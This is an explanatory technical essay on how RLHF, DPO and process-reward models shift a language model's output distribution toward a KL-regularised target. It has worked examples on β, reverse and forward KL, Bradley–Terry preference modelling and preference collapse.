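# RLHF, direct preference optimisation and process-reward models as ways of moving a policy toward a target distribution

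## Language models as policies, and how to measure the distance between distributions

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers change how it answers. Part of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Much of the rest is training on feedback, in which a person or a program judges the model's own answers and training makes those judged better more probable. The literature on feedback often refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and process-reward models (PRMs).

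Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, shows the effect of post-training with a small example. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from 2024, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a list of dates and other stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gives the name and the years in office, then stops. The fact was available to both models, but they assign different probabilities to the possible continuations.

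We can describe training on feedback as moving a probability distribution. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) shows that RLHF in its usual form is a special case of distribution matching. In distribution matching, one first specifies the desired distribution over texts, called the target π*, and then trains the model to approximate it.

### The probability of a whole answer

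Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, with tokens y₁ to y_T. The model only ever predicts one token at a time, but the chain rule of probability turns those predictions into a probability for the complete answer, as RLHF Book's *Definitions* sets out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Suppose the prompt asks what colour a ripe banana is, and the answer is "Bright yellow". The model gives "Bright" a probability of 0.2 as the first token. It then gives "yellow" 0.9, and after "Bright yellow" it gives 0.5 to the token that ends the answer. The whole answer has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. Without the end token, the product would be the probability of any answer that starts with "Bright yellow", including "Bright yellow with brown spots", and the probabilities of all answers would not sum to one.

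These products shrink quickly with length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A harder problem is that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of length 200, far too many to sum over. One can still compute the probability of any given answer and draw samples. Much of the difference between RLHF and DPO comes from how they work around this limitation.

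In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this definition in two ways. The action can be the next token, with the prompt and everything written so far as the situation, or it can be the entire answer, with only the prompt as the situation. Because of the product above, both readings give an answer the same probability, so authors switch between them freely. Treating the whole answer as one action is natural when a judge scores only the finished text, but the token-level view is needed when individual steps are scored.

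Feedback training usually involves the policy being trained, π, and a reference policy, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before feedback training. The reference is typically the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The training objective includes a penalty for moving π away from π_ref.

### What the feedback consists of

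The most common kind of human feedback is a choice between two answers. Someone asks for an email telling their landlord the boiler has broken, gets two drafts, and picks the one they would rather send. The choice shows which draft they prefer but not by how much.

A judge can also score a single finished answer. This is called outcome feedback, and the score is an outcome reward. If the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with an answer key or running the code's tests, it is usually called a verifiable reward.

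Process feedback scores each step of a solution, as a maths teacher does when ticking or crossing each line of a long division. It can disagree with outcome feedback. Suppose a pupil has to find the price of three pens at £4 each with £2 off, and writes "3 × 4 = 13" and then "13 − 2 = 10". Outcome feedback gives full marks because the answer, £10, is right, while process feedback marks both lines wrong. Conversely, if nine correct lines are followed by a slip in the tenth, outcome feedback marks the solution wrong, while process feedback marks nine lines right. Researchers disagree about whether a step score should measure if the line is correct or if the solution is still likely to end well, and the choice has large consequences for training.

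Scores are already numbers, whereas comparisons have to become numbers before a training procedure can use them as rewards. The standard tool is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that a judge's choices are a noisy reflection of these rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

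Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal reward each win half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it wins 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) of the comparisons, or 73%. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 9 and 8 give the same result as rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption about how people choose.

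It also matters which policy produced the answers that the judge saw. Data are on-policy when they come from the current policy, so training must draw new samples as the policy changes. Data are offline when they were collected beforehand and stay fixed. The RLHF Book notes that people who work on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, for samples from the checkpoint at which training began. Those samples no longer represent the current policy once training has moved it away from that checkpoint.

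The weakness of offline data is that they may not cover the answers the trained policy comes to give. Chen and colleagues list limited coverage among the fundamental difficulties of offline reinforcement learning, along with the mismatch between the data and the policy one wants to learn. In the landlord example, a fixed set of comparisons might contain only polite drafts paired with rude ones. If the trained policy later starts inventing a flooded kitchen in very polite emails, no comparison in the set shows whether that is good or bad.

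### KL divergence, in both directions

To say that a policy is close to a target, or has drifted from its reference, one needs a measure of difference between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same answers,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under P than under Q, and then averages these logarithms, weighting each by its probability under P. The result is never negative. It is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it has no upper limit. People often speak of "KL distance", but it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, since swapping P and Q changes the result.

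In a toy example, a user asks for a pet suited to a small flat, and only three answers are possible. The target distribution gives a horse 1% of the probability and splits the rest almost evenly between a cat and a hamster. A narrow policy nearly always suggests the cat, while a broad policy suggests all three about equally often.

| | Cat | Hamster | Horse | KL(target ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ target) |
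|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad policy | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The two directions disagree about which policy is closer to the target. With the target on the left, the narrow policy comes out far worse, and the terms of the sum show why:

0.50 log(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 log(0.49/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.91 + 0 = 1.57

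Almost all of it comes from the hamster, which is a likely answer under the target but one the policy almost never gives. With the policy on the left, the hamster's term is weighted by the policy's probability of 0.01, so it contributes only −0.04.

With the broad policy on the left, the horse contributes 0.33 log(0.33/0.01) = 1.15, and the other two terms bring the total down to 0.89. The horse barely affects the total when the target is on the left, because its weight is then only 0.01.

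The forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), penalises a policy for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the target, while the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), penalises it for producing answers that are unlikely under the target. If a policy gives zero probability to an answer the target can produce, its forward KL is infinite, but its reverse KL can still be finite. The forward direction is called mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, a mode being a peak of the distribution. These labels describe the kind of approximation each direction favours when the policy cannot match the target exactly. If it can, minimising either KL recovers the target, with a KL of zero.

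The KL divergence is an average over its first distribution, so the direction a training method minimises depends on where its samples come from. Supervised fine-tuning draws its examples from a fixed dataset, and Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book that its loss is the forward KL to that data, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy itself. With a KL penalty in the objective, it amounts to minimising the reverse KL to a target distribution, which is the reference policy reweighted towards answers with high reward.

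The penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is also a KL divergence and is easily confused with the distance to the target. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference, so the penalty is zero whatever the distance to the target. Successful training reduces that distance while increasing the penalty.

Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so practitioners estimate the penalty from samples. They sample an answer from the policy, add up its token log-probabilities under the policy, and subtract the same sum under the reference. Suppose training has doubled the probability of "Bright" in the banana example, from 0.2 to 0.4, and left the answer's other token probabilities unchanged. The answer now has probability 0.18 under the policy and 0.09 under the reference, so this sample contributes log 2, or 0.69. A single sample can be negative, when the policy assigns the answer a lower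 probability than the reference does, but the true average cannot. The distance to the target is much harder to measure, because computing the target's probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer.

### The three methods, and what kind of thing each is

RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons, then trains the policy on its own samples to increase the reward minus a penalty of β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The RLHF Book traces the method to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 on agents that played Atari games, and its use on language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019.

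*Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023) introduced DPO, a way to learn from preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the reference policy as the baseline for both.

A process-reward model (PRM) reads a worked solution and scores each step, often with the probability that the step is correct. According to the RLHF Book, Uesato and colleagues compared process with outcome supervision in 2022, and many later PRMs use the training loss from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023.

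A process-reward model (PRM) is a source of scores, while RLHF and DPO are procedures for training a policy. Scoring a solution does not change the policy's probabilities. A developer can use the scores without training the policy, either to pick the best of several finished solutions or to abandon weak branches of a search. The developer can also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, just as RLHF uses the scores from its reward model. It makes sense to ask whether RLHF or DPO produces a better policy from the same comparisons, or whether a PRM scores solutions more accurately than a model that scores only outcomes. But a developer does not have to choose between DPO and a PRM, since a PRM can also select the pairs on which DPO trains.

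Describing training as moving a policy towards a target distribution is exact only under certain conditions. One of them is a KL penalty, which not all training recipes still include. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipe for the Chinese model GLM-5 removes the penalty, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither the penalty nor a reference policy. If such systems have a target at all, it has to take some other form.

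Three questions remain for each method. What is its target, meaning the distribution that would perfectly satisfy the training objective? What must be true of the people who compare answers, the rewards and the data for that target to be the right one? Does training reach it?

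## The distribution that KL-regularised reward training aims at

For a single prompt, which the formulas below leave out, the policy stage of RLHF maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is an average over answers drawn from π. The formula is the same whether r comes from a learned reward model or from an automatic check. A few lines of algebra show exactly which policy maximises it.

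### Deriving the target

Both terms are averages over π, so they fit under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now take −β outside the sum and write r/β as log exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities in the denominator summed to one. They don't, so divide them by their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). That gives a proper distribution:

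π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z π*(y) in place of the denominator and separating out log Z leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on π, so the only way to raise J is to lower the reverse KL from the policy to π*. J reaches its maximum, β log Z, when the two are identical. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved the result using the reverse KL in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). If a model cannot represent π* exactly, the policy with the highest J among those it can represent is still the one with the lowest reverse KL to π*.

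*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same result with calculus, maximising J with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise J. Because J is strictly concave in π, only one policy meets this condition.

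The derivation requires β > 0 and a reward with an upper bound, since otherwise Z could be infinite. It also requires π to produce only answers that π_ref can produce. Language models formally satisfy this because they give every token some probability, but the reference still strongly affects the target. Suppose the best answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a mediocre answer has one half. The target makes them equally likely only if the best answer's reward is higher by 13.1β.

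### What β does to the target

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. They sum to Z = 2.15, and dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the β = 1 row below.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) |
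|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With a very large β the target is the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. At β = 1 the most likely answer is B, although B is neither the most likely answer under the reference nor the one with the highest reward.

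At β = 1, a policy that always answers C scores lower on the objective than the untrained reference. The reference scores J = 0.50, which is its average reward with no penalty. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2, but the penalty of log 10 = 2.30 brings its score down to −0.30. The target scores log Z = 0.77. At β = 0.5 the penalty halves, so always answering C scores 0.85, which is higher than the reference's score but lower than the target's 1.06.

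π* depends on r and β only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards, and Korbak and colleagues call it a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, β has a plain meaning. The target multiplies the weight of every right answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged. The odds of being right (the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one) grow by the same factor. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proposes that developers choose the share of right answers they want and calculate β from it. If the reference is right half the time, a target that is right 99%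 of the time needs β = 0.22. If the reference is right once in a thousand attempts, the same target needs β = 0.087.

The right answers keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. In Dymetman's toy case, the reference gives five answers the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are right. As β approaches zero, the target approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. This limit is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being right, which is what sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer would produce. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and proves that, of all distributions that produce only right answers, it is the closest to the reference in KL divergence.

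Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. With no penalty, every policy that is always right has an average reward of 1, including one that always gives the same right answer. The filtered model still maximises average reward, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) also points out, but it ties with infinitely many other policies unless there is a penalty, however small, to break the tie.

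We cannot skip β and train directly towards the filtered model by minimising the reverse KL. Any language model gives some probability to wrong answers and the filtered model gives them none, so the reverse KL is infinite however rare the mistakes are, while the forward KL stays finite.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π_ref as the prior over texts, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF performs variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior too hard to compute by searching a family of manageable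 distributions for the one with the lowest KL divergence to it.

Their appendix starts from control as inference, a framework that turns the choice of good actions into a question about probabilities. It introduces a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means "this is optimal", and sets

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

A probability cannot exceed 1, so every reward must be zero or negative. Bayes' rule then says that the probability of an answer, given O = 1, is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / Z, which is the target for β = 1. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and this gives

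log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1. The left-hand side is log Z, and the gap between them is KL(π ‖ π*), as in the identity derived above.

In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0 without changing the target. The probabilities of O = 1 are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we draw answers from the reference and keep each A with probability 0.14, each B with probability 0.37 and every C, about 29 answers in 100 remain, of which 28% are A, 38% are B and 34% are C. This rejection sampling produces π* without training, but it discards most of the answers drawn.

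### Whether exp(r/β) is evidence

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a likelihood is the probability of something that could have turned out otherwise. For some rewards r, exp(r) is a likelihood in this sense. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the example of r as the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and the target at β = 1 is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* uses the same construction with the log-probability of receiving positive feedback.

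Changing β breaks the correspondence. Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had both approved the text, and β = 0.1 raises it to the tenth power, although nobody collected the extra judgements. Developers choose β because the resulting model behaves well, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view so far offers limited guidance on such settings.

A reward model fitted to comparisons fits the Bayesian interpretation even less well, because under the Bradley–Terry model exp(r) is not the probability that a judge approves of an answer. Suppose the evidence in the example were an actual event, that a judge prefers the sampled answer to a separate answer with reward 1. The likelihoods are 0.27 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.73 for C, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19. The RLHF target at β = 1 is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which shifts much more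 probability toward the high-reward answer. The two agree only if the rival answer is so good that all three would almost always lose to it, since σ(z) is close to e^z when z is very negative.

With a right-or-wrong check, the real likelihood is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives the filtered model. Using a positive β amounts to assuming that the check sometimes passes wrong answers. At β = 0.2, it would pass one wrong answer in 148.

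Fan more carefully calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and π* a generalised Bayes posterior, or Gibbs posterior. Generalised Bayes still multiplies the prior by a weight and rescales the result, but it allows any score in place of a log-likelihood, so it describes RLHF accurately. The word "evidence" is right only when someone has calibrated the reward as a log-probability and left β at 1.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

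The more useful part of the Bayesian reading is the distinction Korbak, Perez and Buckley draw between modelling, which means deciding what distribution one wants, and inference, which means producing samples from it or something near it. A model can then be bad either because the target was wrong or because training did not reach a good target.

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. If a dialogue system must never swear but may otherwise behave normally, the target can be the reference distribution with all texts containing swear words removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. RLHF approximates a target by changing the model's weights, while decoding-time methods leave the weights unchanged. Filtering, for example, discards unacceptable samples, and other decoding-time methods adjust the token probabilities as the model generates text.

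Generative distributional control takes this division as its procedure. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, begin with constraints on the output as a whole. A constraint can apply to every text, such as "each one is about sport", or to the collection, such as "half of them mention a woman". Among all distributions that satisfy the constraints, the target is the one with the lowest KL from the original model. It has the form

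p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … )

where each φ is a measurable feature of a text and each λ is a weight. When every constraint must hold for every text, the target reduces to the original model with all the violating texts removed.

This target has the same form as the RLHF target, with the weighted features as the reward, but the method solves for the weights. In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and the goal was 50%. The odds have to rise by a factor of 12.5, so the weight λ must be log 12.5, or 2.53. An RLHF run with β = 1 and a bonus of 2.53 for each biography of a woman would have the same target, but a developer would have to know that number in advance. Without a KL penalty, no size of bonus would train the model to reach 50%. Any positive bonus makes 100% optimal, and a bonus of zero leaves the model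 unchanged.

To approximate the target, Khalifa and colleagues minimise the forward KL. They cannot sample from the target directly, so they draw from a proposal distribution, which at first is the original model. They then train the policy to make these samples more likely, weighting each by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the proposal. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it replaces the proposal. Updating the proposal helps when the original model rarely satisfies a constraint. GPT-2, for example, produced the word "amusing" in about 6 texts in 100,000.

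About 36% of the trained model's biographies were about women. The target was 50%, within a small numerical tolerance, so the shortfall comes from the model's imperfect approximation of the target distribution. An ordinary RLHF run doesn't reveal this error, because nobody computes what its target distribution would look like.

### Does the KL term explain RLHF's success?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley then argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for training language models. They use a double dissociation, which removes each of two parts in turn to see which is responsible for the result. Reinforcement learning without KL minimisation leads to degenerate text, while KL minimisation without reinforcement learning works well. They conclude that KL minimisation, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF.

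Both theory and experiments suggest that a policy trained to maximise reward without a KL penalty can degenerate. If one answer has the highest reward, the optimal policy without the penalty gives only that answer, even if the reward is perfect. Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with plain reward maximisation on 17 tasks, in which GPT-2 had to include a particular word, touch on a topic or satisfy a classifier. Plain reward maximisation reached a high reward early and moved the policy very far from the original GPT-2. When the classifier rewarded very positive text, the policy produced phrases such as "beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality".

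But in the same experiments, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty sometimes produced repetitive samples too. On the very positive task, the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" made up 4,418 of its 10,000 samples, and one other opening made up another 3,560. The reward was a yes-or-no verdict, so at any β the target keeps GPT-2's own proportions among the texts that pass, and GPT-2 does not produce any one sentence 44% of the time. The target was therefore varied, and the run missed it despite the KL term in its objective.

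Generative distributional control is the original example of KL minimisation working without reinforcement learning. On the 17 tasks, it came closest to the target and had the best diversity, with slightly lower reward than the KL-penalised baseline. In each round of *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA-7B wrote a batch of answers, a reward model picked the best, and LLaMA-7B learned to imitate it under a KL penalty. In sweeps of 100 training runs, reward rose in 85% of the SuperHF runs but only 15% of the RLHF runs, and 37% of the RLHF runs diverged. The two methods did equally well when GPT-4 judged the answers. More recently, Fan showed that fine-tuning on samples from the reference policy, each weighted by exp(r/β), minimises the forward KL to the RLHF target. This method performed on a par with standard baselines on Qwen3 models.

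These results make a good case that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms are dispensable, but they don't show that the reward is. Mukobi and colleagues select answers by reward in every round, Fan weights samples by reward, and in generative distributional control the constraint features take the reward's place in defining the target. If the reward is removed and the KL term kept, the best policy in the A, B, C example is the starting model, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that describing RLHF as reward maximisation leaves out something essential about its target distribution.

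### Training without a KL term

Since 2025, several recipes for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards have dropped the KL term, which casts doubt on the claim that reward training degenerates without it. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a well-documented case. Its stated reason is that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, the recipe raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from near zero to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier run on the same base model.

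Papers differ in how they treat the KL penalty. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the training objective as expected reward alone, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) starts from the same expression and then describes a KL penalty as "commonly added". The penalty is clearly optional for this kind of task. The likely reason is that junk text, such as "beautiful quality" repeated many times, can satisfy a classifier for positive text more easily than it can match a mathematical answer key.

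A defender of the KL view can reply that these runs stay near π_ref without an explicit penalty because they start there and stop after a limited number of small updates. In an idealised case, limiting the updates is exactly equivalent to a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr), for a small step size η, and then rescales. The result is the policy that maximises reward minus 1/η times the KL from the previous policy. After n updates the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(nηr), which is the RLHF target for β = 1/(nη), so training for longer has the same effect as a smaller β. In the A, B, C example, ten updates with η = 0.1 lead to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and ten more lead to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

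Actual training follows this path only loosely. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, an ordinary gradient step raises each right answer's score in proportion to its current probability. Common right answers therefore become more probable relative to rare ones, whereas the idealised update keeps their proportions fixed. *DAPO* reports something similar in its first runs, where the policy's randomness fell quickly and the sampled answers to some prompts were nearly identical.

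*DAPO* kept the samples more varied by loosening a different constraint. The training algorithm gives no incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, usually 20%. For a token at 0.01 the limit is 0.012, but for a token at 0.9 it is above 1, so the constraint restricts unusual choices but not common ones. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%. The claim about degeneration still holds in a weaker form. Without a KL term, something other than the optimum of the objective has to preserve variety. The reply about short training is less convincing here, because *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that the policy needs to move far from its starting point.

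### When one best answer is enough

Collapse onto a single answer may be correct for a decision-maker, although we have assumed so far that it is a failure. If a doctor asks which of three doses is safest and the reward ranks them correctly, recommending the worst one 28% of the time, as the target at β = 1 would, has no merit. The same is true for an agent that books flights or edits files, and for most systems that act in the world. A model of text, however, is meant to represent the range of things people might write.

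Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a language model should not produce only its best text, even if the reward were perfect. They accept that only the single best output might matter in translation or summarisation. But they would keep the whole distribution because its spread shows how uncertain the model is, and because combining many sampled answers often works better than taking the single most likely one.

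Someone who wants a decision-maker can answer that variety, where it has value, should be part of the reward. If a user wants ten different slogans, the developer can score the ten together and penalise near-duplicates. Staying close to the reference is a crude substitute, because web text is not a guide to how varied ten slogans should be. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and stops its outputs from becoming too unlike the older samples used to train the reward model.

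How useful the KL penalty is depends on how far one trusts the reward. In the example, the target at β = 1 has an average reward of 1.06, while always answering C would give a reward of 2. If the rewards are right, the target therefore gets 0.94 less reward per answer on average. If C's score of 2 is a mistake by the reward model, the target limits the effect of that mistake by answering C only about one time in three.

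## What human comparisons reveal about the reward

RLHF and DPO both infer a reward from comparisons, and both use the Bradley–Terry model to do it. Given pairs in which raters chose answer y_w over answer y_l, training minimises the average of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

In RLHF, r is the output of a separate reward model. DPO puts the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), in its place. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and the data are unlimited, minimising this loss recovers the probability p that a rater picks A over B, and with it the difference in reward:

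r(A) − r(B) = log( p / (1 − p) )

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The model gives each answer a single reward that applies to every rater, so it treats disagreement between raters who want different things as inconsistency in one person's choices.

Choices must also be consistent from one pair to the next. Reward differences add across pairs, so the odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 for each pair, so A must beat C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. If C usually beats A instead, no reward function can fit all three results.

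The last assumption is that the noise in people's choices depends only on the difference in reward. Suppose two emails are identical except that one has a typo. Nearly everyone picks the clean one, so the fitted difference is large, although the typo hardly matters. Two very different emails might split the raters evenly even though each rater cares strongly which one gets sent. The fitted reward measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, which can differ from how much better they think it is.

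### The missing constant

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on reward differences, and raters compare answers to the same prompt, so comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt x only up to a constant c(x). Economists would call this a limit on identification. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same.

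The missing constant does not change the target, because it scales every answer's weight and Z by the same factor. But it makes scores for different prompts incomparable, so a poem with a score of 3 is not necessarily better than a tax explanation with a score of 1.

This works only if the comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other, each pair's rewards have their own unknown constant, and the data don't determine how the target should divide probability between the pairs. In practice the reward model supplies the missing information by generalising from other prompts.

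The target distribution depends on the size of the reward differences, though not on where the reward scale starts. If tired raters pick A over B 60% of the time and careful raters do so 80% of the time, switching to the careful raters raises the fitted difference from 0.405 to 1.386, and the target gives A more probability at the same β.

### A divided public and a nearly unanimous policy

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of raters prefer coffee while 40% prefer tea. The fitted reward for coffee is then higher than the reward for tea by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the reference policy suggests each drink half the time, the target's odds of coffee are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the target is 60/40, the same as the raters' split. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the target is about 98/2.

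The reference matters just as much. The table shows how often the target suggests coffee for three reference policies.

| Coffee under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

Only one of the nine entries matches the raters. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this mismatch mainly to the reference policy. It persists even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference usually gave one answer in the pair nearly all the probability. Length may explain part of this, since every extra token makes an answer less probable.

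Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from 2022 papers by Ouyang and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, who compared trained raters with one another or with researchers. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, two randomly chosen people would disagree 23% of the time at a split of 87/13, and 37% of the time at about 75/25. Real datasets mix easy pairs with near-ties, and we can't tell from the rates alone how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from real differences in taste.

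### Should a policy reproduce the split?

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). For the two drinks, this gives a 60/40 split. They intend it only for prompts whose answers depend on opinion. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across answers, and prove that no other bonus works, apart from adding terms that do not affect the optimum.

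If the bonus replaces the KL penalty for every answer, the reference policy no longer keeps the output close to normal text. OPT-1.3B, trained this way, had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the KL divergence between how the policy and the reward model split probability within pairs of answers. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

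That is an improvement, but 1.57 is still far from a match. A policy that gave all its probability to an answer with a 21% share under the reward model would score the same. The experiment also compares the policy with a reward model, not people. It does not test the effect of a small β, because the rewards used for matching were also rescaled in the runs with other values of β.

Another problem with matching whole texts is that one opinion can have many wordings. Suppose there is one way to suggest coffee, with a reward of 0.405, and three ways to suggest tea, each with a reward of 0. The matching policy gives them weights of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, so it suggests coffee only a third of the time. A KL penalty handles this better. If the reference gives coffee half its probability and divides the other half equally among the three tea answers, the target at β = 1 is 60/40 again.

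A 60/40 policy also may not serve people better. If each user gets one suggestion, always suggesting coffee satisfies 60% of them, while matching the 60/40 split satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Matching is easier to justify when someone uses the policy's answers to learn how opinion is divided. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether its customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat one, and so needs the proportions.

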